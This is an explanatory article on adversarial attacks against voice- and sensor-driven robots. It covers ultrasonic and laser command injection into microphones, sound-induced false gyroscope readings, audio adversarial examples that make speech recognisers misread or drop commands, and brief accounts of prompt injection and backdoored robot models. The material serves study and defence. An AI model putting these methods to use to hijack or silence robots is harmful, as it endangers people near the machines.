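# Can a robot's mind be hacked by sounds or signals? Adversarial triggers in embodied AI

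## What does it mean to hack a robot's mind with a sound?

Embodied AI refers to AI systems that sense the physical world and act in it through a body, such as an arm, a vehicle, a drone or a humanoid. These systems act on data from their microphones, cameras and motion sensors, so someone who can manipulate that data can change what the machine does, sometimes without touching it or logging in to it. Researchers call an input adversarial when an attacker has crafted it so that a system misreads it or acts wrongly on it. The trigger is the particular sound, word, object or signal that sets off the unwanted behaviour.

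In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety problems in embodied AI, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "embodied AI" only for machines whose learned perception and planning run in a continuous loop with physical action. A welding arm that repeats one programmed path is a robot but not embodied AI, and it has no learned model for a sound to mislead. In embodied AI, a mistake in perception affects how the machine moves, and the physics of the moving body can make the mistake worse before anything corrects it.

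In 2026, in a model apartment in Wuhan, somebody said "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast" to a SeeLight S1, a wheeled household humanoid from the Chinese company GigaAI. According to Global Times' *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, the robot fetched bread, warmed some fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes. Global Times also reports complaints that tidying four books can take more than five minutes, and Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* quotes a humanoid designer, Mark Rolston, who expects such machines to get nothing done in homes this year. A spoken request like the one for breakfast has to go through many steps before the robot moves.

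### From the microphone to the motors

A microphone contains a transducer, which turns air vibrations into an electrical signal, and a circuit that amplifies, filters and digitises that signal. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who attacked a robot arm through its sensors, point out in *Phantom Menace* that ultrasound and laser light can both interfere with this process. The robot's software works from the digitised signal and cannot check it against the actual sound in the room unless another sensor covers the same event.

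Next, a model called a speech recogniser turns the recorded speech into text. Another model then turns the text into movement, and *VLAS* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs for this step.

A language-model planner is a language model that turns a request into a list of steps, which other software carries out. The robot has a set of trained skills, and the model has to put them in a useful order. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* gives the example of "clean the kitchen", which the planner splits into clearing the counter, loading the dishwasher and wiping the surfaces.

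A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a single model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Its output is numerical. In the VLA that Zhao and colleagues built, one step of movement consists of seven values, (x, y, z, φ, θ, ψ, g): the gripper's position in space, its rotation about three axes, and its state, open or closed. The researchers cut the range of each value into 256 equal bins and give each bin a token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. The model then produces a movement the way it would produce a sentence, one token after another:

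p(a | s, O) = p(a₁ | s, O) × p(a₂ | s, O, a₁) × … × p(a₇ | s, O, a₁, …, a₆)

Here s is the instruction, O the camera images, and a₁ to a₇ the seven tokens. Every factor depends on both s and O, so a change to the sound or the images can shift any of the tokens. The model has no hand-written rules between its inputs and these tokens.

The motor controller is the last in the chain and makes the joints carry out the movement. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes the three tiers of Helix 02, the humanoid control system made by the American company Figure AI. One tier handles language and planning, a faster one connects the sensors to the joints 200 times a second, and the fastest corrects balance and coordination 1,000 times a second. The fastest tier does not process the meaning of the request, so a robot with the wrong task can still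 keep its balance while doing it.

Builders also combine the designs: the planner in Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* can call a VLA, or a navigation program, as a tool. The difference still matters to an attacker and to anyone investigating afterwards. A planner produces a list of steps that a person can read, and in the plain version of the design it can choose only among skills the robot already has. A VLA outputs numbers, though some VLAs write out their reasoning first. Google DeepMind (2025) describes one that works out in words that sorting laundry by colour means putting white clothes in the white bin, and then moves a sweater. But *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) lists among its hazards a robot that produces a sensible plan and then acts against it.

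### Robots that listen without a transcript

The speech recogniser is optional. An audio language model takes sound directly as input, without a separate transcript, and a VLA can take in speech the same way. Zhao and colleagues built their VLA this way because a transcript loses the speaker's identity, emotion and intonation. For example, if there are three cups on the table, a robot that receives "Please pick up my cup" only as text cannot tell who is speaking, so it may not know which cup to pick up.

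Feeding speech directly into the VLA also makes the robot respond faster. *Late Breaking Results* (Nan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay between a spoken instruction and the start of the robot's action at 324 milliseconds with a speech recogniser in front of the VLA and 109 milliseconds without one. But the direct version had a lower task success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its assigned task. On two sets of simulated tasks it scored 89.2% and 86.0%, against 95.6% and 95.0% for the version with text. The real loss may be smaller, because the paper labels the text condition an "oracle", which usually means that the model received perfect transcripts.

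Commercial humanoids are moving in this direction too. Infobae's *Crean robots que piensan y actúan para ayudar a personas* (2026) reports on a model from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree that handles hearing, vision and whole-body control in one system. In a demonstration, a user told the robot to stop while it was adjusting a hospital bed, and it stopped at once. A robot beside a patient should do this, but it also means that anyone who can produce a voice the robot accepts can interrupt it. If such a robot keeps no transcript, there is no written record of which words or noise it acted on.

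### What "mind" means here

Talk of robot minds comes partly from robotics companies and security researchers, who call parts of a robot's system its "brain". Zhu Zheng, a co-founder of GigaAI, told Global Times that dancing and flips rely on a robot's "cerebellum" and housework on its "brain", and Google DeepMind likens its planner to a high-level brain. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) sort earlier research into work on a "vulnerable brain" (the language model) and work on a "fragile body" (sensors, motors, control), and argue that many failures come from how the two fit together.

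A robot's "mind" here is the process that turns its inputs into actions. Hacking it with a sound means using the sound to make that process produce an action the user did not ask for, or to keep it from producing the one they did. The term does not imply that the robot is conscious, and none of the attacks depends on whether it is. Similarly, an ice pack held against a thermostat turns the heating on simply because the thermostat's reading controls the boiler.

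### Four routes into the chain

Suppose somebody wants the breakfast to go wrong. The routes open to them differ in where along the chain the first error appears.

Signal injection attacks a robot through its sensors. It makes a sensor report something false by using physical energy that the sensor wasn't designed to measure. For example, an inaudible ultrasonic signal can make a microphone record a command that no one spoke. The speech recogniser may then transcribe the command correctly, because the fault is already in the recording.

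An attack can also work when the microphone records a sound accurately but the model misinterprets it. For example, a slightly altered song on the radio can still sound like a song to people while the speech recogniser transcribes it as a command. The best-known cases of this kind are visual. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, mentions altered stop signs that vision models classified as speed limit signs.

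In prompt injection, the sensor and speech recogniser both work, but the model wrongly treats text or speech from its surroundings as an instruction from its user. For example, if a voice on the television says to leave the fridge open, the robot leaves it open. Ma and colleagues attribute this weakness to the lack of strict isolation between a language model's standing rules and the input it receives from users or the environment.

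A backdoor is behaviour that someone planted in a model during training and that stays hidden until its trigger appears. A robot might cook without incident for months, then stop checking whether the pan is hot when a guest uses a certain harmless-sounding phrase. The robot's maker may have had no part in planting the backdoor. Sinha and colleagues note that robot models are often built from language models trained on internet-scale data, which roboticists often cannot fully inspect, and that a backdoor in the language model can pass into the robot.

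Real attacks mix these categories. When Lu and colleagues inject false speech into a microphone, the method is signal injection, but the injected content is an instruction that the model mistakes for the user's. Surveys also classify attacks differently. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts adversarial attacks in the digital domain and sensor spoofing in the physical one, whereas *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts tampering with road signs as an adversarial attack. An attack's position in the chain is more useful to know than its category because it determines which defence could help; a microphone that rejects ultrasound, for example, does not block audible speech from a television.

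### How this differs from breaking in

In ordinary hacking the attacker gains access to the robot's software over a network. Xing and colleagues name default passwords and unencrypted connections as typical openings, and the flaws that researchers reported in the wireless connections of Unitree's robots belong to the same family. An intruder with enough control of the software has no need to fool the model, because they can send commands to the motors directly. Someone who plays a sound has no account on the robot, and their only influence is through what the model makes of the sound. (A backdoor does require access, but to the training data or the model, perhaps long before the robot reached the kitchen.)

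The remedies differ too. A manufacturer can often fix a vulnerability in ordinary software with an update. NIST points out that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that exist for parts of cryptography. Developers therefore mostly adopt defences because they seem to work in practice, and a new attack may defeat them.

Many robot models are too large to run on the robot, so they run in the cloud. Sinha and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises the connection between the two and edits a caution sign out of the camera images before they reach the model. This attack is hard to classify because the attacker breaks in, but the robot then goes wrong just as it would if someone had tampered with the camera.

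### What the attacker gets

An attack by any of these routes can make the robot fail at its task, as when noise drowns out the command to make breakfast. It can also make the robot do something the attacker chose, as when a false voice sends it to unlock the back door. This generally takes more precision than spoiling a task.

Whether a robot fails or follows an attacker's order does not determine whether someone gets hurt. A robot that fails may drop a hot pan on someone's foot, while one that follows an attacker's order may only open a cupboard. The danger depends on the robot's body, its task, who is nearby and what else can stop it. Fast Company reports that the SeeLight S1, for example, should freeze the instant it touches a child or a pet. Harm can also happen without an attacker. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and a chance reflection can produce the same failure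 in a robot's perception.

### Reading a threat model

Security papers use a threat model to state what the attacker is assumed to know, have access to and want. NIST classifies attacks by similar factors, and by whether they happen during training or deployment. Lu and colleagues use a typical threat model for a deployed robot. Their attacker wants to make the task fail by causing the robot to act unexpectedly, or even to perform a particular wrong action. The attacker can send laser light, electromagnetic interference or ultrasound into the sensors but cannot edit any digital data, and does not know the model's design or which sensors and speech recogniser the robot uses.

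The study's threat model does not limit how close the attacker can be to the robot, which matters a good deal in a kitchen. The attacker's goal is to make the task fail, and the study measures the task success rate. A low rate shows that the robot did not finish, but not whether the attacker chose what it did instead. In the simulated voice attack, the false speech told the robot to stay still, so obeying the attacker and simply failing to act would look the same.

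The assumption that usually matters most is how much the attacker knows about the model. White-box attacks are made with access to the model's internals and black-box attacks without it, while Xing and colleagues use "gray-box" for partial access. An attacker who has the internals can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. An attacker who doesn't has to probe the system by trial and error, or build the input on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target.

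Much of the research studies the easier, white-box case, in which the attacker can see the model's internals. Li and colleagues list 29 adversarial attacks on machine vision, 20 of them white-box. Only six are both black-box and physical, the combination closest to what a stranger with no inside knowledge could try on somebody's robot. White-box access is plausible, though. According to Infobae, Unitree has released the code and weights of an earlier VLA, so anyone can download that model and study its internals. They would still have to guess at a particular robot's sensors and any further training its owner had given it.

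## How can sound and light corrupt what a robot's sensors report?

Signal injection works because no sensor responds only to what it was built to measure. A microphone made for speech also responds to light and to ultrasound, which is sound too high for people to hear. The sensors that measure a robot's tilt also respond to sound. Researchers worked out most of this between 2015 and 2021, mainly on phones, smart speakers, drones and toys. Robots contain the same kinds of parts, so the same physics applies, though attack distances and success rates may differ.

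### How a microphone records a sound nobody can hear

Human hearing stops at about 20,000 vibrations a second, or 20 kilohertz (kHz). Engineers design microphones around the same limit, and a filter removes anything higher before the signal becomes digital. An ultrasonic signal can still reach the speech recogniser because the microphone and its amplifier slightly distort it before the filter.

An ideal microphone would put out a voltage y in proportion to the incoming sound x. A real one behaves more like this:

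y = a₁·x + a₂·x²

Here a₁ is the ordinary gain and a₂ is the strength of the distortion. With ordinary speech the squared term hardly matters. But suppose that x is a steady high tone of frequency f_c whose strength follows a speech signal m(t), much as an AM radio wave follows the announcer's voice:

x(t) = (1 + m(t))·cos(2πf_c·t)

All the energy in x lies close to f_c, so a person in the room hears nothing. Squaring it, with the identity cos²θ = ½(1 + cos 2θ), gives

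x² = ½(1 + m)² + ½(1 + m)²·cos(4πf_c·t)

The part with the cosine sits around twice f_c, and the filter removes it along with the original tone. What remains contains no high tone at all. Multiplied out and scaled by a₂, it is

a₂·(½ + m + ½m²)

The ½ is a constant offset. The m is the speech, back at its normal pitch and within the band the filter passes. The ½m² is distortion that makes the recovered speech rougher than the original.

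For example, suppose the "speech" is a 400 Hz hum and the high tone is 30,000 Hz. The air then carries three inaudible tones, at 29,600, 30,000 and 30,400 Hz. Squaring produces tones at the differences between their frequencies, so the recording contains a 400 Hz hum that nobody heard and a fainter 800 Hz hum from the ½m² term.

To test whether a whole spoken command survives this treatment, *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) began with the single word "Hey" and measured how far recordings of it departed from the original. Speech recognisers can usually handle scores below 8 on the scale used. An ordinary recording scored 3.1, and the one recovered from ultrasound scored 7.6, just within that limit.

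The researchers then tested the attack on 16 device models running seven speech recognition systems, including phones, a watch, a laptop, an Amazon Echo and a car. They counted a trial as a success only if the recogniser's text matched the command word for word. By that standard, the attack worked on nearly every combination of device and system. Phones accepted commands to place calls or switch to airplane mode, the car's navigation system accepted a false instruction, and the Echo correctly transcribed a command to open the back door. Voice matching gave only partial protection, since 35 of 89 synthetic voices could wake a phone assistant that the researchers had trained on a different voice.

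The attack's maximum range was short, from 2 to 175 centimetres depending on the device. Among iPhones alone, the maximum range for control commands varied from 4 to 175 centimetres, and one model accepted only the wake word. Since all of these phones ran the same assistant, Zhang and colleagues attributed the variation mainly to the microphones, amplifiers and filters. Two phones of the same model behaved similarly, so an attacker who buys the victim's model can learn a good deal about the victim's device. Success also depended on background noise. A watch obeyed the airplane-mode command every time against recorded office noise, 80% of the time against café noise and 30% against street noise.

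*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017), parallel work from Princeton, reported a somewhat longer range, with 100% success against an Android phone at 3 metres and 80% against an Echo at 2 metres.

Loudspeakers distort strong signals just as microphones do, so if an attacker turns an ultrasonic speaker up far enough, the speaker itself produces the hidden command as sound the owner can hear. Another group reduced this problem by dividing the signal among many speakers and reached about 7.6 metres. The survey *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) still lists extending the range without audible leakage as an open question.

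### Speaking to a microphone with light

Light carries further than ultrasound and makes no noise. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) pointed a laser at a microphone's opening and varied the laser's brightness to match the waveform of a recorded command. The microphone put out the same waveform, as if somebody had spoken. This attack does not depend on the squared term, because the microphone's output is roughly proportional to the changes in brightness.

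To find the cause, the researchers opened a microphone and lit its parts separately. The strongest signal came from the chip that converts the membrane's movement into a voltage, because light generates a current in a semiconductor. That signal vanished when they covered the chip with opaque resin. Light on the membrane still produced a signal, and they suspect the light makes the membrane vibrate.

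They then tested 17 voice-controlled devices, counting a device as vulnerable at a given distance only if it recognised the whole set of test commands three times in a row. All 17 were vulnerable at 30 centimetres with ideal aim. Two smart speakers were still vulnerable at 110 metres, the full length of the corridor, to a beam no stronger than a legal laser pointer's. Phones and tablets needed a stronger beam and were vulnerable only up to 5 to 20 metres, depending on the device. In the most realistic trial, a laser in a bell tower successfully sent a command to a device on a window sill 75 metres away, behind closed double glazing.

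The attacker needs a clear line of sight and careful aim. The attack fails suddenly when the beam spreads too far or slips off the microphone opening. One speaker recognised 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres but none at 27. All the targets stood still. Keeping a small spot of light on a microphone would be much harder on a humanoid that turns and walks. A wider beam would make aiming easier but needs more power, and powerful lasers can blind people, whatever the robot does.

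The beam hit only one of each device's several microphones, and the devices acted on the command even though the other microphones hadn't picked it up. None of the devices compared the signals from its microphones, though this comparison is one of the sensor cross-checks that could stop such an attack.

Sugawara and colleagues also tested what the false commands could achieve. Smart speakers opened garage doors in response to an unfamiliar voice. The researchers could unlock a Tesla through a linked voice assistant but could not start it without the key nearby. They could unlock a Ford and start its engine, but the engine cut out as soon as they shifted out of "Park". An attacker could not drive either car away, because both had a check that did not depend on the voice.

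### Why the results depend on the device and the room

Someone reading only the best results could conclude that any voice-controlled machine will obey an ultrasonic whisper. Later work is more sober. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, call the earlier ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks highly sensitive to the device and its surroundings, and unreliable for long, structured speech. (Near-ultrasound lies around the upper edge of human hearing, where ordinary speakers can still produce it.)

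Air absorbs high frequencies strongly, and echoes from walls and furniture interfere with the direct sound. At 20 kHz the wavelength is only about 1.7 centimetres, so a small change in position or angle can alter what reaches the microphone. Consumer speakers and microphones also behave irregularly at the top of their range. A signal that works on one phone on one table may therefore arrive garbled at another phone, or at the same phone after somebody has moved it.

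*DolphinAttack* reports a forty-fold difference in range between phones from one maker, which is hardly robust. This supports Ling and colleagues' criticism of the older attacks, though they had some interest in finding fault with them because they were presenting a new method. They report that their method delivered longer inaudible speech to voice-driven language models through ordinary consumer speakers, so the unreliability of the older attacks is not a lasting protection.

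A robot's motor noise and moving microphones should hinder an attack that only works within a few centimetres. But the robot may also move that close to a speaker somebody has left on a shelf, so nobody has to carry the speaker to it.

### How sound moves a motion sensor

A robot that balances on two legs or flies on four rotors has to know at every moment how it is moving. It relies on accelerometers, which measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. The small, cheap versions in phones, drones and robots contain a microscopic mass on springs. When the chip accelerates, the mass lags behind and the springs stretch by some distance d. Combining Newton's law with the law for springs gives the acceleration:

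a = −k·d / M

where k is the stiffness of the springs and M the mass. The chip measures only d and works out the acceleration from it. Anything else that moves the mass therefore looks like acceleration. A gyroscope uses a similar structure, except that it keeps its mass vibrating all the time and measures the sideways push that rotation gives it.

Sound is a wave of pressure, and ordinarily it is far too weak to move the mass noticeably. But a mass on springs has a natural frequency, like a child on a swing. Small pushes that arrive in time with the swing add up, and the same pushes at any other rhythm mostly cancel. The name for this build-up is resonance. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, write the resulting measurement as a sum:

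measured motion = true motion + A₁·A₀·cos(2πf·t + φ)

Here A₀ is the strength of the sound, f is its frequency, φ is its starting phase, and A₁ describes how well the sound reaches the mass, which is highest at resonance. The researchers checked the formula by shaking an accelerometer on a platform while switching a tone on and off beside it. As the formula predicts, the sensor's output was the sum of the two signals.

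Manufacturers usually try to give gyroscopes a resonant frequency above the range of human hearing, so that everyday noise won't disturb them. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, scanned 15 types of gyroscope with sounds up to 30 kHz and found that seven resonated, some of them at audible frequencies. The data sheets for five of the other eight list resonant frequencies that the scan did not find, so more than seven types may be vulnerable.

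They then built two drones, each with one of the vulnerable gyroscopes and a small speaker fixed 10 centimetres above it. The first drone lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software calculated rotor speeds directly from the gyroscope's readings without checking whether they were plausible, and during the attack the rotor commands jumped between the highest and lowest permitted values. The pilot's throttle had no effect. When the researchers switched off the sound in the recorded trial, the drone could climb again. The second drone flew normally because its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, and a magnetometer, or electronic compass, also tracked its heading.

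We can learn little about range from these trials because the speaker was mounted on the drone. Son and colleagues instead calculated a range. Sound levels fall by 20·log₁₀(r) decibels when the distance grows r times, or about 6 decibels for each doubling, so a very powerful source that produces 140 decibels at one metre still delivers 108.5 at 37.58 metres, which they considered enough for an attack. Nobody in the study brought down a drone from that calculated distance, and the researchers note that aiming sound at a drone in flight is difficult. Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023), at the same institute, returned to the problem in *Un-Rocking Drones* and also examined how a drone might recover.

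### From shaking to steering

The attack made the drone fall but did not steer it. Resonance by itself makes the gyroscope's mass swing equally far both ways, and software finds a robot's heading by adding up the gyroscope's readings over time. The false left and right turns cancel over each full cycle, so the readings are very noisy but add no lasting error to the heading. To steer a machine, the attacker needs false readings that favor one direction or change slowly enough for the machine to follow.

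The way in which sensors take readings can provide one. A sensor does not record its signal continuously but samples it a fixed number of times a second, f_s. If a vibration of frequency f is too fast for that rate, it shows up in the samples as a slower one. This is aliasing, and the false frequency is

f_alias = |f − n·f_s|

where n is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Film cameras produce the same effect when the wheels of a moving wagon seem to turn slowly backwards.

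If a sensor samples a 5,003 Hz vibration 1,000 times a second, it records a gentle 3 Hz sway, which a robot's controller could easily treat as real movement. The vibration completes 5.003 cycles between samples. The five whole cycles don't affect the reading, because they return the wave to the same point, so only the extra 0.003 of a cycle shows. Over 1,000 samples, these extras add up to three cycles. At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample would catch the wave at the same point, and the record would be constant, as though the robot were speeding up or turning steadily in one direction.

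A filter in front of the sampling stage should remove such fast vibrations. Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. In 75% of the models, the filter let through enough of the vibration to produce a false, fluctuating reading. In 65%, the amplifier could not handle the full swing of the signal and cut off one side more than the other, which shifts the average away from zero. The filter removes only fast changes, so this constant shift passes through.

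To show what this could do, the researchers made a Fitbit count 3,000 steps an hour that nobody had taken. They also played a doctored music file on a phone that controlled a toy car by tilting. The music disturbed the phone's accelerometer, which let them drive the car without moving the phone.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, object that this falls short of controlling a finished product. In the component tests, the sensors were exposed and the researchers could watch their output directly, and the toy car experiment pushed the readings in only one direction. The more basic objection is that no sensor samples at a perfectly steady rate, and aliasing multiplies any drift in that rate by n. If a sensor samples a 20,000 Hz vibration 200 times a second, n is 100, so a drift of 0.01 samples a second moves the alias by 1 Hz. A false reading meant to stay constant then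 starts to sway, and the left and right halves of the sway cancel again.

Their answer was to accept the sway and make its two halves unequal. If the false turning rate peaks at A₊ in one direction and A₋ in the other, and the sway has frequency ε, the software's estimate of the heading moves in each cycle by

θ = (A₊ − A₋) / (π·ε)

If the peaks are equal, this is zero. If the attacker weakens the sound whenever the sway goes the wrong way, the estimate drifts steadily in the direction the attacker wants. A phone lying still on a table reported more than 1,000 degrees of rotation, nearly three full turns, in about 25 seconds. A second version of the attack reverses the false signal just as it is about to swing back, so both halves push the estimate the same way.

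Tu and colleagues tested 25 devices, and 23 reacted to sound. They could steer 17 of these, had very limited control over two and could only disrupt the remaining four. One small self-balancing robot sped up in the direction of the false rotation. In another, the sound could only disrupt the accelerometer, and the robot stopped working and fell over. The researchers also controlled the direction and speed of the motor on two self-balancing scooters, but with the wheels off the ground and nobody riding. They expect that a rider's movements could counteract the attack, so the trials don't show what would happen on a pavement.

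Disrupting a device can be dangerous even when the attacker can't steer it. One of the four devices that Tu and colleagues could disrupt but not steer was a soldering iron that cools down when its accelerometer has registered no movement for a long time. Sound alone made the tip heat up repeatedly with nobody holding the iron.

The attack has severe practical limits. A balancing robot that the attackers could steer reacted visibly from up to 7.8 metres away, the greatest distance for any device, while some devices reacted only with the speaker right against them. To control a device, the speaker had to be at a half to a third of the distance that produced a reaction. The attackers had to study an identical device beforehand, then watch the target and adjust the sound by hand for 10 to 60 seconds before they could start steering. They worked indoors with foam around the set-up to reduce echoes.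 A moving target would be harder to aim at and to monitor.

Distance and aim no longer matter if the attacker can run software on the device itself. In another experiment, an app played ultrasound through a phone's own speaker while reading the gyroscope, and adjusted the sound automatically. It turned the direction shown in Google Maps by more than a full circle one way and then back again. A humanoid with a speaker and a gyroscope in its torso is similar to a phone in this respect. However, an attacker who can run software on the robot has already partly hacked it by ordinary means.

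### Cameras and distance sensors

Light can interfere with sensors designed to detect it. Sugawara and colleagues review experiments in which strong light blinded cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Later groups sent precisely timed light into lidar and made it register an object that was not there. An attacker can likewise use sound to overwhelm the ultrasonic distance sensors on cars or feed them false echoes.

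Sound can also corrupt a camera's images. Many cameras have a stabiliser, which uses motion sensors to detect shaking and shifts the lens or the image to compensate. If sound makes those sensors register shaking when the camera is still, the stabiliser compensates for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. *Poltergeist* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used this effect to attack object detectors. Suitable patterns of blur could make a detector miss an object, detect one that was not there or give it the wrong label.

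The first step is easy to believe because Tu and colleagues had already used sound to turn two hand-held camera stabilisers away from where they were pointing. The stabilisers gradually corrected some of the error by using the direction of gravity as a reference. There is no such reference for correcting blur, so the detector has to use the blurred image.

*Poltergeist* is hard to place among the four routes because the false reading comes from a motion sensor, but the mistake that matters happens in the vision model. Checking the camera for stray light would find nothing, because the camera correctly recorded the light that came through a lens that was moving when it should have been still.

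### Silence, noise, false readings and commands

The easiest attack is to stop the robot from hearing, because the attacker needs only enough energy to swamp the sensor and does not have to know how the robot uses it. Sugawara and colleagues could drive an exposed microphone chip to its limit with a very weak beam of light. A robot that cannot hear may miss a breakfast order, which does little harm, but it may also miss a shouted order to stop.

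Attacking with noise takes slightly more knowledge, since the attacker has to find the sensor's resonant frequency. The effect depends on the robot's body. A drone or a two-legged robot needs good motion readings all the time and may fall within moments of losing them, while an arm bolted to a bench doesn't need to balance. The attacker can choose when the disruption starts but has little control over where the robot ends up.

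A false reading gives an attacker some choice of direction and speed, but the control is crude. A false tilt can make a balancing robot move forwards, but it can't convey a command such as "unlock the back door". In a humanoid built in tiers, like the ones described earlier, the fast tier that corrects balance would act on the false tilt before any language model had processed it, so even a planner with perfect judgement about which orders to follow would not help.

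Only the attacks on microphones have delivered a meaningful command. This is easier in one respect than steering a scooter, because the attacker doesn't need to know about the robot's joints or balance. They supply a sentence, and if the speech recogniser and the planner accept it, the robot uses its own skills to carry it out. But more steps have to succeed. The speech has to stay recognisable despite distortion and the room's acoustics, the robot has to accept the voice, and the task has to be one it can do. A transcript may record the false command, whereas a false gyroscope reading leaves only numbers that may look like a stumble.

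## How can altered audio mislead the models that interpret speech?

An altered song or remark can mislead a speech recogniser or an audio language model even when the microphone records it faithfully. These models learn from examples which patterns of sound go with which words, and the patterns they rely on only partly match the ones people listen for. A few seconds of recorded sound consist of tens of thousands of numbers, and changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large change in the model's output.

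### Searching for a small change

Speech recordings often contain 16,000 numbers per second. Call the whole list x. The attacker looks for a second list of the same length, δ, so small that x + δ still sounds like x, although the model turns it into a sentence y of the attacker's choice. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, treated this as a minimisation problem:

minimise |δ|² + c·ℓ(x + δ, y)

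The first term, |δ|², is the sum of the squared changes, so it grows as the change gets louder. The second contains the model's loss on y, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is 13.8 if that probability is one in a million, 0.7 if it is one half, and zero if it is one. A higher value of the constant c puts more weight on making the model output the sentence, relative to keeping the change quiet.

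In training, developers use calculus to adjust the model and lower its loss on the correct transcript. The attacker uses the same calculus but leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the recording to lower the loss on a false transcript. For each number in the recording, the calculation shows whether a small increase or decrease would make the false transcript more likely. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is a white-box attack.

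Carlini and Wagner altered 100 recordings to make Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech recogniser transcribe them wrongly, with ten chosen sentences for each recording. Every attempt produced the chosen sentence exactly. At its loudest, the change was on average 31 decibels below the loudest point of the recording, or about a thirty-fifth of its amplitude. They could also make the recogniser transcribe classical music as a chosen sentence, but the change had to be louder, at 20 decibels below the music. Making it transcribe speech as silence was easiest, because this only requires suppressing sounds already in the recording rather than adding new ones. A change more than 45 decibels below the speech was enough.

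None of these recordings still worked when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone. Adding even faint random noise to the file could also break the attack.

### Getting the sound across a room

Echoes, distance and background noise all alter a sound on its way to the microphone, so a change that the attacker has fitted to one exact list of numbers arrives as a different list. The usual answer is to fit it to many rooms at once:

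minimise the average over rooms t of ℓ(t(x + δ), y), keeping δ below a loudness limit

Here t simulates a room by adding the echoes a microphone would pick up, given the room's size and the positions of the speaker and microphone. Suppose one candidate δ has a loss of 0 in one room and 12 in nine others, while a second has a loss of 2 in all ten. The averages are 10.8 and 2, so the search selects the second, which works tolerably in every room. Later studies add simulated background noise in the same way.

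In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) altered recordings to make Google's Lingvo speech recogniser transcribe a sentence chosen by an attacker. They prepared the recordings using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others. These recordings produced the attacker's exact sentence 63% to 65% of the time, while recordings prepared without the simulated rooms never did. Lingvo transcribed only 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly in the same test rooms, so it was more reliable on the attacker's sentences than on normal speech. An attacker can keep adjusting a sound until the model is nearly certain of it, which ordinary speakers don't do. However, all the rooms were simulated, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their recordings did not fully work when played through the air.

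### Hiding the change under louder sounds

Keeping δ quiet is a crude way to hide it, because people notice a faint hiss in a pause but miss a much stronger sound under a loud note. This effect is called masking. A loud sound makes weaker sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, and engineers can calculate a threshold θ(k), the level below which a listener will miss an added sound at frequency k. Qin and colleagues replaced the penalty on loudness with a penalty on whatever rises above that threshold:

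minimise ℓ(x + δ, y) + α × average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where p(k) is the level of the change at frequency k and α sets the balance between the two aims. If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, a change at 38 costs nothing and a change at 45 costs 5. The attacker can then add a good deal of energy, provided that it stays under the louder sounds. Schönherr and colleagues developed a similar method for another recogniser at about the same time.

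The masked recordings still produced the chosen sentence every time the researchers fed them in as files. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 listeners online to test whether people noticed the changes. When asked about one clip at a time, listeners reported noise in 19% of the untouched clips, 23% of the masked ones and 66% of those made by Carlini and Wagner's method. When they compared untouched and masked versions side by side, they picked the untouched one as more natural 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

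Alterations designed to work when played in a room were much easier to notice, because a sound that has to withstand echoes needs more energy than the speech can mask. Even with masking, listeners heard noise in 83% of these recordings, compared with 6% of the unaltered clips in the same test. The attack's success rate in simulated rooms also fell to about 50%.

Another weakness of masking is that a simple filter can remove the hidden change by discarding the parts of a sound that people can't hear, and a recogniser loses little without them.

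### A short clip that silences a recogniser

All these attacks start from a known recording, and Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour of computing to make one example, so an attacker cannot prepare one for a sentence somebody is about to say. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for one clip that would work when placed before any speech.

One attack targeted Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognisers. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece and stops when it produces a special end-of-text marker. The researchers searched for a sound that makes this marker the most likely first piece, and optimised it over thousands of training recordings at once. The resulting clip lasts 0.64 seconds, is quieter than speech, and probably sounds like static. When it is added to the start of a recording, Whisper stops before writing a word.

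They made a separate clip for each of eight versions of Whisper. On recordings not used to make the clip, the transcript was empty more than 97% of the time. The clips also worked on more than 90% of the recordings in three other collections, which included TED talks and BBC broadcasts. Random noise of the same length had no such effect. When a clip failed to empty the transcript, the utterance was usually two to four times the average length, and in most versions the transcript still lost at least half its words.

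Suppose a robot takes spoken orders through such a recogniser, and someone shouts a very short command such as "stop". If the transcript comes back empty, the planner has nothing to act on and the arm keeps moving. The attacker has not chosen a new action, and the robot may complete its assigned task perfectly, but somebody could still get hurt because the person who shouted was relying on the robot to stop.

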